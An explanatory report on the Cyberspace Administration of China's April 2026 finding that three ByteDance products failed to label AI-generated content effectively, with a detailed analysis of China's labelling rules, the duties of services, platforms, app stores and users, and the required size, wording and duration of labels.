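# China's April 2026 penalties against three platforms for not labelling AI-generated content

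## What the regulator announced in April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announced that three ByteDance products had broken Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content. The products were Jianying, a video-editing app; Maoxiang, an app for talking to AI characters; and Jimeng AI, a website that generates images and video. ByteDance is the Beijing company that created TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The CAC said its local branches had summoned the products' operators, ordered them to correct the breach, warned them and punished the individuals responsible.

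Four Chinese agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures) in March 2025. The Measures have been in force since 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Article 3, published in the CAC's notice issuing them, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), provides for visible labels, which are notices in text, sound or graphics that users can plainly perceive, and hidden labels, which a service writes into the file's data, where users do not readily notice them.

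*Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua the day after the announcement, gives figures for the scale of AI use in China. The country had 1.125 billion internet users, and 602 million of them, a little over half, used generative AI. People in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, or over 5 million a day, a 14-fold rise on the year before. Xinhua gave no source for the number of clips, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

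### The wording of the notice

GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), a machine translation of what looks like the whole announcement, is four sentences long. The CAC's own Chinese page has not been found, so any close reading relies on that translation and on news reports from the same week. These sources agree on most points, but not all.

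The announcement begins with the finding that recent inspections had turned up problems with labelling, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* for the state-run newspaper China Daily. In the translation, the three products "did not effectively implement" the requirements. The word "effectively" probably matters, because with it the finding stops short of accusing ByteDance of having no labels at all. Jiang includes the word, as do Chen and Cash (2026) in *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, a Reuters report. A one-line summary on DoNews' *剪映* page, where the Chinese technology news site collects its stories about Jianying, omits it, which makes the finding sound harsher than the one the CAC seems to have made.

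The CAC cited three legal texts: the Cybersecurity Law, which is the general statute; the Interim Measures for generative AI services (the Generative AI Measures), in force since August 2023; and the Labelling Measures. Article 1 of the Labelling Measures lists the other two as part of their legal basis. It also lists the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a set of 2023 rules on services that generate or alter media, from which the labelling duties derive. No account of the April notice mentions these Provisions, but the CAC's list was probably never meant to be complete. The translation has "violating laws such as" before the three names, and TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, likewise has "including".

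The CAC summoned the companies, ordered them to correct the breach (a rectification order) and gave them a warning. A summons (*yuetan*) is a formal meeting to which a regulator calls a company to answer for a breach. GMT8 Press translates the term as "interviews" and Xinhua as "regulatory inquiries", which both sound too exploratory, since the CAC had already made its finding. Nobody reported that any of the three products had to suspend service or leave the app stores. The CAC had used app-store removals in an earlier labelling case, in November 2025, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) records.

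The part about individuals is the least clear. Jiang wrote of "strict penalties on responsible personnel", TechNode wrote of "stricter accountability", and DoNews did not mention individuals in its summary. "Penalties" suggests that the regulator punished someone under a legal provision, while "accountability" could mean only that the company reprimanded someone or withheld a bonus because the regulator wanted it to. It is unclear from the English accounts which happened.

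In the rest of the notice, an unnamed CAC official said that platforms must follow the labelling rules strictly and that the regulator would keep strengthening its supervision. TechNode also reports that the official ruled out any compromise or circumvention, but this remark is not in the machine translation. Either TechNode paraphrased freely or the translation is missing a clause, so it would be unwise to rely much on the remark.

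### The three products

Of the three, Jimeng is the clearest case for a labelling rule, since its whole purpose is to generate images and video. Jianying is mainly an editor for footage that people have shot themselves, and in December 2024 DoNews described it as the largest video-editing tool in China. But it can also generate content, and in April 2021 it gained a function that turns typed text into a finished video. Its users can therefore produce clips that are wholly real, wholly artificial or somewhere in between. Maoxiang's users, according to Jiang, create and share virtual characters and stories and interact with them, so a conversation there may need a label as much as a file does. The CAC made a single one-sentence finding for all three, although it is hard to see how the fault would take the same form in each.

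English reports use different names for the three products. Most call Jianying "CapCut", which is also the name of the version that ByteDance sells abroad. They are separate products, listed as such in a DoNews story about a manager who had run both. The CAC acted against the Chinese one, since the Chinese headline on the case includes Jianying but not CapCut. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration concluded investigation into CapCut, Jianying, Maoxiang, and Jimeng AI* (2026), an entry in a policy tracker, lists both, making four products instead of three. Maoxiang is also called "Catbox" or "Cat Box", a literal translation, and "Cici" in Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026). Jimeng is also called "Dreamina" and, in the machine translation, "Instant Dream AI".

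The Chinese and foreign versions differ in more than name. On 27 March 2026, a month before the notice, DoNews reported that CapCut had released a new video tool abroad. It ran on Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video-generating model, and came with C2PA marking, an international industry standard for recording where a file came from. So ByteDance knew how to put information about origin into AI video. The CAC did not say whether Jianying and Jimeng did anything comparable for users in China, in the form that Chinese rules require.

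ByteDance is also a very large player in this market. In May 2026 DoNews relayed a report that the Seedance models accounted for 80% of the computing power used for AI video generation. That figure is somewhat suspect because it is not clear which market it describes. But even if the true share is half as large, a labelling fault in ByteDance's tools could put a great many unlabelled clips into circulation.

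### A central notice, local penalties

The CAC is a government office that also acts as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. It issues announcements under either name, so someone who follows them in Chinese could easily think they came from two regulators. The April notice appears from its translation to have used the government name. Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), a July notice about short videos that passed off staged scenes as real, used the Party name.

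The CAC's local offices, which are in the provinces and in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, took the measures in April. *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that the CAC directed local offices to summon the three products. The machine translation uses the softer word "guided". Jiang wrote that the local authorities "have taken" their measures, so the action was apparently over, or at least well under way, when the central office announced it.

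This is the normal division of labour. Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the Deep Synthesis Provisions, makes the national office responsible for coordinating supervision across the country and the local offices responsible for their own areas. According to the July notice, the central office likewise had the local offices concerned summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not labelled staged videos properly. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a September notice on a wider campaign against misuse of AI, describes the local offices' work at greater length. The Zhejiang office gave the main platforms in its province individual advice on compliance. The Guangdong office called the main platforms to meetings and pressed the makers of several apps, one by one, to fix breaches.

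The central office wrote the announcement, but whichever local office handled the ByteDance case would have the facts and any formal decision. This makes it harder to find out what happened to the company.

### What the CAC did not disclose

The largest gap in the notice is that the CAC did not say whether visible labels, hidden labels or both were missing or faulty. A service can fail to label "effectively" by adding no label, adding one that nobody notices, or showing a visible label on screen but leaving the hidden one out of the file. Some of these failures would mislead viewers directly, while others would mainly make it harder for another platform to recognise the clip as AI-generated later. The notice is consistent with any of them, and the fault could differ between products.

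The CAC also did not say how many items were unlabelled, how long the fault lasted, or when the inspections took place beyond "recently". The regulator does publish numbers in other cases. TechNode (2026) reported that a February 2026 campaign over unlabelled AI content led to penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. The difference is probably that accounts and deleted posts are easy to count, while a defect in a tool affects everything the tool produces. This is a guess, however, and the CAC could have said how many files its inspectors checked and how many failed.

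The deciding office is also unknown. Beijing's is the obvious candidate because ByteDance has its headquarters there, but Jiang wrote that the regulator had summoned the "operators" of the products, in the plural, so several companies and several local offices may have been involved. No local decision on the case is known, from Beijing or anywhere else.

Chen and Cash noted that the CAC listed its measures "without giving details", and no account of the notice mentions a fine or any sum of money, including the 50,000 yuan that has circulated as a ceiling. The omission is some evidence that there was no fine, because the CAC did mention fines in its September notice. It listed them there, along with warnings, removal from app stores and closure, among the steps it takes against AI services that refuse to correct a breach. The evidence is not strong, because the April list of measures is open-ended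 in the translation ("measures such as"), as is the list of laws.

The CAC also did not disclose the names or positions of the people it held responsible, any deadline for the corrections, or whether the operators had already made them. Digital Policy Alert reasonably lists the case as a concluded investigation, but the translated notice contains no statement that the matter is closed.

The CAC chose to give the products' full names. In the September notice, it partly hid the names of several AI services whose characters had produced sexual content, showing only the first and last character of each name with asterisks between them. Trivium China's phrase for the April announcement, "names and shames", seems right, and the other measures are so vague that the publicity is the only part of the penalty outsiders can observe.

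There is no known reply from ByteDance to the notice, at least in English, and the reports by Reuters, China Daily and Xinhua carry no comment from the company. The closest thing to a reply is *抖音关于落实《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》一周年工作成效的公告* (2026), a statement that ByteDance's short-video platform, Douyin, published on 31 August, the eve of the Labelling Measures' first anniversary. In it Douyin described a steady roll-out of AI labels and its efforts to get creators to declare AI content themselves. The statement covers Douyin's own progress and does not answer the finding against Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng.

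## Who has to label AI-generated content

The Labelling Measures give duties to four groups: services that generate content, platforms that distribute it, app stores, and the people who post it. The duties overlap, so more than one group is usually responsible for labelling a clip or checking its label. Generation services, which include all three products in the April notice, have the most duties.

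### How the duty developed

The Deep Synthesis Provisions contain the core labelling duty. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for generating or altering media with AI. Article 16 requires a provider to label everything that people generate or edit with its service, without interfering with their use of it, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the service could confuse or mislead the public. Providers of other deep synthesis services only have to offer a conspicuous-labelling function and tell users that they can use it. The later distinction between hidden and visible labels grew out of these two articles, although neither uses those terms.

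The Generative AI Measures added little to the labelling requirement, since their article 12 refers providers back to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but they did more to define who is covered. Article 2 covers services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A design studio that runs a model only for its own staff therefore has no duties as a provider, though it would still have a user's duties if it posted the results online.

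Any special state rules on news publishing, film-making and the arts also take precedence over Article 2. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation by Xie, Ren and Zhou, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes these activities as outside the Generative AI Measures altogether. That seems to be a misreading, because the special rules take precedence only where they exist. A film studio that offered a public video generator would still have to label its output unless a film regulation provided otherwise.

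The Labelling Measures then made a general duty specific by setting out where a visible label goes in each medium, what a hidden label has to record, and what distribution platforms, app stores and users must do. In answers that the CAC published with them, an official called the Measures a "normative document" that fills in requirements from earlier rules, including a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. A normative document ranks below a regulation such as the Deep Synthesis Provisions and cannot create penalties, so article 13 of the Measures leaves penalties to other laws.

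The official said the drafters did not require hidden labels within text itself, or digital watermarks (signals hidden in the image, sound or video) in media files, because these were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Companies had about six months to prepare. The technical details are in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025 (the labelling standard), which took effect on the same day as the Measures.

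Newer rules add duties for particular products. Since July 2026, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou, services that offer continuing emotional interaction with a simulated personality have had to remind users that they are dealing with an AI. Maoxiang's characters may well fall under that rule, depending on how they behave. An April 2026 draft on digital humans, such as virtual presenters, would make the provider, the user and the distribution platform all responsible for keeping a "digital human" notice on screen throughout.

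### Services that generate content

The labelling standard defines a generation service as any organisation or individual that uses AI to provide generated content to the public, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require a service to own its model.

When a small app buys its video from a large model company, both seem to fit the definition, so it is unclear which must label the content. The Deep Synthesis Provisions place the labelling duty on the service provider and not on its "technical supporter", which suggests that the app is responsible. But the standard's wording on interfaces could extend the duty to the model company. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law journal article on labelling duties, lists overlap between the parties responsible for labelling as one of the drafting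 flaws in the Labelling Measures.

Article 5 requires a generation service to put a hidden label in the metadata of the files it produces. Metadata is descriptive information stored inside a file. The label records that the content is AI-generated, which service made it and the number the service gave the content. Article 5 has no exception for content that nobody could mistake for real, such as a cartoon dragon.

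The visible label is compulsory in fewer cases. Article 4 requires one only for services that fall under article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which lists these types, in each case where the service may confuse or mislead the public:

- chat, writing and other services that generate or edit text in imitation of a person;
- services that synthesise or imitate voices, or that edit speech so as to change someone's identifying features significantly;
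- services that generate, swap or manipulate faces, or manipulate poses, in images and video;
- services that generate or edit immersive, realistic scenes;
- any other service that can generate or significantly alter content.

The last item is so broad that the list excludes very little. An annex to the labelling standard makes this clearer by adding text-to-image, music, text-to-video and image-to-video services as typical cases, although the annex is only informative. The condition about confusion is the main limit, if there is one. It requires only that confusion is possible, so a regulator does not have to show that anyone was fooled.

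Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) gives an example of the confusion the rule is meant to prevent, which a realistic clip of an ordinary event can cause as well as a deepfake of a politician. In August 2025, a month before the Labelling Measures took effect, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou named Wang Hao posted an AI-generated clip of his "new Maybach", with nothing on screen to show that it was artificial. People congratulated him, and "old friends" rang to ask for loans. Wang actually owned a van worth less than a tenth of the Maybach's price.

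The rule is less clear about content that is obviously artificial. The Chinese wording ties the risk of confusion to the service, and a service such as Jimeng can produce both a cartoon dragon and a realistic car. On that reading, Jimeng has to label both. The condition could also be read as applying to each clip separately. That would exempt the dragon, but the service would have to judge every output before deciding whether to label it. Labelling everything is easier and safer, so a careful company would probably do it under either reading.

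For text, article 4 lets a chat service put the label in the interface or beside the text instead of inside it, so Maoxiang would not necessarily have to mark every message from a character. But when a service lets users download, copy or export generated content, the resulting file must contain a visible label. Otherwise, a notice on Jimeng's web page would satisfy the rule but disappear as soon as someone saved the video.

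Article 8 also requires the service to explain its labelling methods and styles in the user agreement and to prompt users to read the relevant terms carefully.

### Copies without a visible label

As an exception, Article 9 allows a generation service to supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it. The user agreement must make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used, and the service must keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months.

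The CAC's official justified the exception by citing the practical needs of industry. An advertising agency, for instance, might want an image without a visible label to work into a poster. The official said that users who obtain such a copy must still declare that it is AI-generated and add a visible label before they release it to the public.

Article 9 mentions only the visible label, so a copy lawfully supplied without that label must still carry the hidden one, which records the content's origin in the file's metadata.

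An export without a visible label may be lawful or may breach article 4, depending on whether the user asked for it, what the agreement provided and whether the service kept the log. Lawful and unlawful files may look exactly the same, so an inspector who downloads an unmarked video from Jimeng has grounds for suspicion but would have to check ByteDance's terms and records to be sure.

Article 9 also does not make clear what counts as a request. If a service has an "export without label" button and a paragraph about responsibility deep in its standard terms, pressing the button is arguably a request and accepting the terms is arguably an agreement. If that is enough, the exception could become the normal way to export. Under a stricter reading, the service would have to tell the user about the labelling duty at the moment of the request. This fits the article's purpose better, but the article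 does not explicitly require it. The service may also delete the log after six months, even if the clip is still circulating.

### Platforms, app stores and users

Article 6 requires a distribution platform to check each uploaded file for a hidden label and to put a notice beside content that is, may be or appears to be AI-generated, depending on the evidence. The platform must also give users a way to label their posts, remind them to declare AI content, and add its own details to the metadata of content it has identified. These duties apply even if the platform doesn't generate AI content itself. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), an English legal summary, can be read as limiting them to platforms that do.

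Xinhua reported that in the first four months, major generation services labelled more than 150 billion items, while leading social media platforms added notices to more than 220 million, a ratio of roughly 700 to 1. Much of the difference is probably text and images that people generated for themselves and never posted.

App stores have a narrower task. When they review an app for listing or launch, article 7 requires them to ask whether it offers AI generation and, if it does, to verify its labelling documents. The 2023 rules already required them to check the safety assessments and registrations of deep synthesis apps, so this adds an item to an existing review. The English translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls app stores "Internet application distribution platforms", which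 makes them easy to mistake for sites that distribute content. Xie, Ren and Zhou mistakenly assign the app-store check to content platforms.

The check has an obvious gap, because a website such as Jimeng does not go through an app store.

Under article 10, users who post AI-generated content on a distribution platform must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function. This duty applies to users who received a clean copy under article 9, and to those whose files already have every required label.

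*六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (China Central Television, 2026) reports that from May 2026 the CAC required short-video platforms to make uploaders choose one of six tags before posting. The tags cover fictional or staged content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposts, personal opinion, and "no label needed", which is for records of real life and is not shown to viewers. About a month later, the broadcaster's reporters tried 12 platforms and found that ten, including Douyin, enforced the choice. JD.com and Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, still let them post without choosing a tag.

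Article 10 also bans everyone, including companies, from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, from supplying tools or services for doing so, and from using improper labels to harm others. The ban on forgery matters because a false AI label can discredit a genuine recording. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already prohibited people from removing, altering or hiding labels by technical means. The Labelling Measures added forgery and the supply of tools, but also the word "maliciously", without defining it. The older ban doesn't require malice and is still in force, so a person who removes a label without malice probably still violates it.

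Xinhua's reporters found the banned services for sale on shopping and social media sites, with label-removal tools starting at 9.9 yuan (about 1.4 US dollars) and custom work costing thousands. Some sellers only crop the picture, but technical experts told Xinhua that evasion now also involves cleaning the metadata, converting the file repeatedly and reposting it across platforms.

### A clip from Jimeng to a short-video platform

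Suppose a user asks Jimeng for a ten-second video of floodwater running down a city street. The user downloads the video, opens it in Jianying, and cuts the first three seconds because the street still looks dry. The user then adds 20 seconds of real phone footage of heavy rain and posts the 27-second clip on Douyin.

Jimeng's duties are the clearest. Because it is a text-to-video service and a realistic video of a flood could easily mislead people, it must put a visible label at the start of the video and include that label in the downloaded file. The file also needs a hidden label that identifies Jimeng as the source. If the user had asked under article 9 for a copy without the visible label, Jimeng could have provided one, but it would still have had to include the hidden label.

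The position is much less certain in Jianying. The visible label may have been in the three seconds the user cut, and the hidden label may not survive when Jianying writes a new file. The user had an innocent reason for the cut, which makes it hard to call malicious. An ordinary trimming function is also unlikely to count as a tool for removing labels.

Whether Jianying has to restore the label depends on how one reads the export rule in article 4. The rule covers service providers that let users export "generated synthetic content", and it does not specify that the provider must have generated the content itself. Read broadly, it applies to Jianying once a project contains seven seconds of Jimeng's flood clip. The narrower reading relies on the first half of article 4, which is about the provider's own generation service, and gives Jianying no duty when a user simply cuts the clip. The narrower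 reading seems more natural, but it leaves a large gap in the labelling system because most people edit generated clips before posting them.

If the user also has Jianying generate something, such as a synthetic voice reading a flood warning, Jianying becomes a generation service for that part and must add both kinds of label. But the labelling standard allows only one hidden label in a file's metadata, and it has no rule for whose label to use when Jimeng and Jianying have each generated part of the clip.

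Douyin users must declare AI content regardless of what happened before the upload, and the suitable tag is "contains AI-generated content". Even if the user chooses "no label needed", Douyin must check the file and add a notice. If the hidden label is gone as well, Douyin has to rely on visible traces or its own detection.

ByteDance owns all three services. A Tsinghua University Press handbook on Jimeng shows that users can log in to Jimeng with a Douyin account. ByteDance could therefore be better placed than most companies to trace a clip from creation to publication. The Labelling Measures call in general terms for providers to share labelling information, but they set separate duties for each service and do not require ByteDance to trace clips this way.

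### Footage that is only partly artificial

Only seven of the flood clip's 27 seconds are artificial. The Labelling Measures set no minimum for how much of a video must be artificial before it needs a label, so seven seconds appear to be enough, and even one might be. The wording of Douyin's tag suits such a clip fairly well, since "contains" does not imply that everything is fake. But viewers still cannot tell which seconds are real, and they may dismiss the whole video even when its creator filmed an actual flood.

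The rules are less clear when AI only alters human footage. The Deep Synthesis Provisions define deep synthesis to include image enhancement and image repair, and article 16 covers content that users "generate or edit". They would therefore seem to require an unobtrusive label if the user had only sharpened the phone footage with an AI tool. The Labelling Measures, however, define their subject as content that AI has "generated or synthesised", without mentioning editing. It is uncertain whether sharpened footage fits this definition, and the two texts can reasonably lead to different answers.

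The closest thing to a test for the visible label is whether the tool can "significantly alter" the content. Removing some grain from a dark picture probably does not meet that test, while adding water to a dry street clearly does. Many common edits, such as replacing a grey sky or erasing a passer-by, fall between the two, and neither text explains how to judge them. The safest course for a company is again to label too much, although that causes fewer problems for a video generator than for an editor like Jianying, many of whose users are working on their own recordings.

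The uncertainty also affects people who used no AI, or say they used none. In *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”*, a report for China National Radio, Fei (2026) described the case of a user called Tang, who had posted original writing on a content platform. The platform's algorithm classified it as unlabelled AI content, and the platform hid the text and barred Tang from posting. Tang appealed to the platform without success and then sued in the Beijing Internet Court.

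The platform argued that its detection method was a technical secret it did not have to explain. The court accepted that platforms may screen for AI content, but found that this one had not given a reasonable explanation and that its penalty had no factual basis. It ordered the platform to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. Wang Yanjie, a judge at the court, added that it was unrealistic to demand drafts as proof because Tang had written the text on the spot. The ruling helps users by making the platform justify its finding. However, it concerns a contract between a platform and its user, and does not establish how much help from AI makes a text "AI-generated".

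Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University, anticipated this kind of dispute in *明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”* (2025), published on the news site Huanqiu the day before the Labelling Measures took effect. Zhang argued that platforms should be stricter where a hidden label proves that content is AI-generated. Where they only suspect it, they should make it easy for users to object and avoid punishing them severely. The Labelling Measures contain no appeal procedure, an omission that the law journal article also criticises. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers of deep synthesis services to offer an appeals channel, but this is little help to someone like Tang, whose dispute was with the platform that published the text.

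## How the visible label must look

The Labelling Measures require a "prominent" notice on AI-generated pictures and video but do not give its dimensions. Section 5 of the labelling standard does, with separate rules for text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and the screens on which people use AI services, such as a chat window. Some of these rules set measurable sizes and durations, while others, such as the rule that a typeface must be clearly legible, are open to interpretation.

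### Wording and position

A written label must include "AI" or 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), together with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. The standard's examples use a short form, AI生成, and a long one, 人工智能生成合成. Text content can instead carry a small raised mark containing the letters "AI".

The second element rules out some labels that look adequate. On a literal reading, AI创作 ("AI creation") and the English phrase "AI-generated" fail because neither contains the required characters. A brand mark with only the name 即梦AI (Jimeng AI) would fail for the same reason.

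| Medium | Form of label | Position | Minimum text height | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | None | None |
| Images | Words | Edge or corner | 5% of the shortest side | Not applicable |
| Audio | Spoken notice or a set rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Not applicable | Normal speaking speed |
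| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; optional later | 5% of the shortest side | At least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scenes | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; optional later | 5% of the shortest side | None |
| Chat and other interfaces | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | None | Continuous |

Article 4 of the Labelling Measures also requires a notice around the video player. The service has to build this notice into its website or app, because a downloaded file can carry only the label in the picture.

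Oddly, the standard requires a legible typeface for every written label but a legible colour only for labels on text and interfaces. A white label on a video of pale floodwater could therefore comply with the standard's video rules. It would probably still breach the Measures because it would not be prominent.

### Size and duration

Suppose the flood clip from Jimeng is a vertical video, 1080 pixels wide and 1920 high. The text must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5% of the shortest side. The two-second minimum is 48 frames at 24 frames a second, or 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

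Chinese characters are roughly square, so the eight characters of the long label would take up about 432 pixels, or 40% of the picture's width, but only about 1% of its area. The short label is at most half as wide.

The standard does not explain how to measure the height of text. A developer might set the font size to 54 pixels, but font size includes some empty space, and in many typefaces the capital letters are only about 70% as tall as the font size. The "AI" in that label would then be around 38 pixels high. Measuring the visible characters is safer, but it requires a somewhat larger label.

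Because the label's minimum height is 5% of the picture's shortest side, it grows with the resolution. *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes Jimeng's new facility for making 4K video. A 4K picture is typically 2160 pixels on its shortest side, so its label must be at least 108 pixels high. A fixed 54-pixel label would meet the minimum on a 1080-pixel video but would be half the required height on a 4K one.

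The minimum duration is two seconds, however long the video is. That is a fifth of a ten-second clip but only about 0.03 per cent of a two-hour film. A service may repeat the label in the middle or at the end, but it does not have to. Someone who starts watching a long video after the opening may therefore see no label in the picture, even though the file complies.

### Sound

An audio file can have a spoken notice with the same two elements as a written label. The speaker must speak at a normal speed, which the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. If each letter of "AI" counts as one character, AI生成 takes 1.5 to 2 seconds to say, and the long form takes 3 to 4.

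The alternative is a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The standard requires the rhythm to be clearly distinguishable but does not fix its pitch, volume or speed. With conventional Morse spacing and short tones of a tenth of a second, it would last about 1.1 seconds. The CAC official who explained the Measures presented rhythm labels as one of several low-cost ways to comply. They are also less intrusive than a voice, but listeners who do not know Morse code will hear only beeps.

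An audio notice that plays before or after the generated sound is very easy to remove. An editor can cut off the first two seconds, for example, without losing any content. A notice in the middle would be harder to cut out cleanly, but it would also interrupt the recording.

These rules have become more important for Jimeng. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 tested the site's new audio model, Seed Audio 1.5, in *实测音频版Seedance！6分钟影视级声景直出，已上线即梦* (2026). The model can generate up to six minutes of sound at a time, up from two, and combine dialogue, effects, background noise and music. One notice is enough for the whole six minutes.

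The model can also split its output into as many as six separate tracks. If a user exports all six, each would apparently need its own notice. For a half-second sound effect, the spoken notice would be at least three times as long as the effect. A film editor would therefore have a good reason to use article 9 to request a copy without the notice.

In one test, 智东西 stripped the sound from a 15-second video of a clown taking the underground and had the model add footsteps, machinery and other noises to match. Doing this with real footage would combine a real picture with artificial sound, and the standard has no separate rule for that. The file is a video, so the written label presumably applies, but viewers would naturally read AI生成 as a description of the picture. The service could avoid the confusion by using the label 声音由AI生成 ("sound generated by AI"), which contains both required elements.

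### Files from Jimeng

Since the CAC did not specify the faults, those described here and below are only possibilities.

Jimeng's simplest possible fault is that a downloaded file has no visible label, even though the website displays one. The file's label could also be too small, disappear after one second, or consist of a logo without the required wording.

It is less clear whether a label that fades in complies. The standard requires the label on the video's "opening picture", which could mean either the first frame or the opening shot. If it means the first frame, a label that appears half a second later is too late. The difference matters in practice because apps often use the first frame as the video's cover image.

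The label's position can also matter when people reuse a file in another format. Suppose Jimeng puts a correct label in the bottom right corner of a horizontal video, 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. If a user crops the video to a vertical format for phones, only a central strip about 608 pixels wide remains, and the whole label is lost. The standard also permits a label at the middle of the bottom edge. Either position would meet Jimeng's duty, but the middle is the better choice because a label there, at least in its short form, would survive cropping much better.

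### Video edited in Jianying

Jianying might have left the output of its own AI functions unlabelled, or added the label as an ordinary layer that users could delete before exporting. A title or sticker might also have covered the label.

Clips from elsewhere are harder. As the flood example showed, it is uncertain whether Jianying must restore a label that a user has cut off. Even when nobody cuts anything, ordinary editing can turn a correct label into an incorrect one:

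- If the user fits the whole horizontal video into a vertical frame with blank bars above and below, the picture shrinks to 1080 pixels wide. Its 54-pixel label shrinks to about 30 pixels, while the new file still requires 54.
- If the user doubles the speed, a two-second label lasts one second.
- If the user puts the 20 seconds of real rain before the seven seconds of generated flood, the original label appears in the middle of the finished video. The standard requires one at the beginning.

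Jianying could fix the last problem by adding a new label to the opening picture. The file would then comply with the standard, but a two-second notice there would appear over real footage and vanish 18 seconds before the AI-generated flood began. An additional label over the generated part would solve this, but the standard allows it without requiring it.

ByteDance has since connected its products more closely, which could make labels easier to preserve. 凤凰网's *豆包、即梦、剪映终于合体！我花33元搓出了《最后一个上班的人类》* (2026), a test on broadcaster Phoenix's news site, describes how ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao, gained access to Jianying and Jimeng in late November 2026. The tester supplied only a story idea and never touched the editing timeline. Doubao wrote the script, generated the shots with Jimeng and assembled a 48-second film with Jianying.

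The film consisted of four generated clips. If each came with a two-second label and Jianying kept them all, viewers would see labels for eight seconds, a sixth of the film. Jianying could also keep only the first label, which would meet the standard. Either way, the software would make the choice, so ByteDance could not easily blame a user's careless cut if a film made like this came out without a label.

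### Conversations in Maoxiang

Because a conversation has no opening picture or final frame, the standard requires an interface label to stay on the screen, either beside the content or in a place such as the top, bottom or background. It sets no minimum height for this label. One line reading "AI生成" at the top of the chat would be enough if it stayed there and was legible.

Maoxiang could have fallen short by showing the notice only when the app opened, only on a character's profile page, or only in the character's first message, which soon scrolls out of sight. The wording could also have fallen short. "Virtual character", for example, describes Maoxiang's characters accurately but contains neither required element.

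For voice assistants and similar services with frequent exchanges, the standard treats the start and end of the audio as the start and end of one round of interaction, but it does not define a round. If a round is one question and one answer, a service that relied on spoken notices would have to include one in every exchange. At 1.5 to 2 seconds per notice, 50 exchanges would contain 75 to 100 seconds of notices, which would make the conversation hard to bear. Article 4 lets a service put the notice on the screen instead, and an annex to the standard shows one beside an audio player. That is sensible for an app, but a person who talks with the phone in a pocket will not see it.

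People also take content out of Maoxiang. A downloaded portrait of a character needs an image label, and an exported story needs a text label. The requirement is less clear when someone copies a single message. Article 4 mentions copying, but it requires the label in a "file", and text pasted from a phone's clipboard is not obviously one. Screenshots are made by the phone, not Maoxiang, but they would usually include a notice fixed to the chat screen. They would not include a notice that had scrolled out of view.

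### Tests of the products' labels

No known press test compares the labels of Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng before and after 28 April 2026. The two tests from December focused on sound quality (智东西) and on whether a beginner could make a film and what it would cost (凤凰网). They help explain how the tools work, but they are not evidence that ByteDance corrected its labels.

There is also no reliable account of whether paying members of Jimeng could export videos without the AI label. The closest is 购机甄选局's *AI帮你创作营销视频是免费的吗？* (2026), an August post by a shopping-advice account on the web portal Sina. According to the post, the free versions of several video tools, including Jimeng, added a mandatory watermark, and commercial use required payment. This does not establish that payment removed the AI label, because "watermark" can mean several things. CapCut's *AI Video Watermarks* (2026) uses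 the term for visible branding, ownership notices and several kinds of origin information.

A company may legally sell the removal of its own logo, but it may leave out the AI label only under article 9, whose conditions do not include payment.

A journalist could check the current situation with a free Jimeng account and a paid one. The main cost would be the basic membership, for which 凤凰网's tester paid 33 yuan. The journalist would download a video from each account, look for the required wording, measure the text, count the frames, and record any agreement that appeared before the export. For the period before April, the best evidence would be original files that users downloaded at the time and never edited.

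## How the hidden label works and how platforms check for it

The same journalist could also look for the hidden label in the two files' metadata. Annex E of the labelling standard prescribes a single entry called "AIGC" with seven fields. A platform such as Douyin can read the entry when someone uploads the file, and an investigator can use it to find out which service made the clip.

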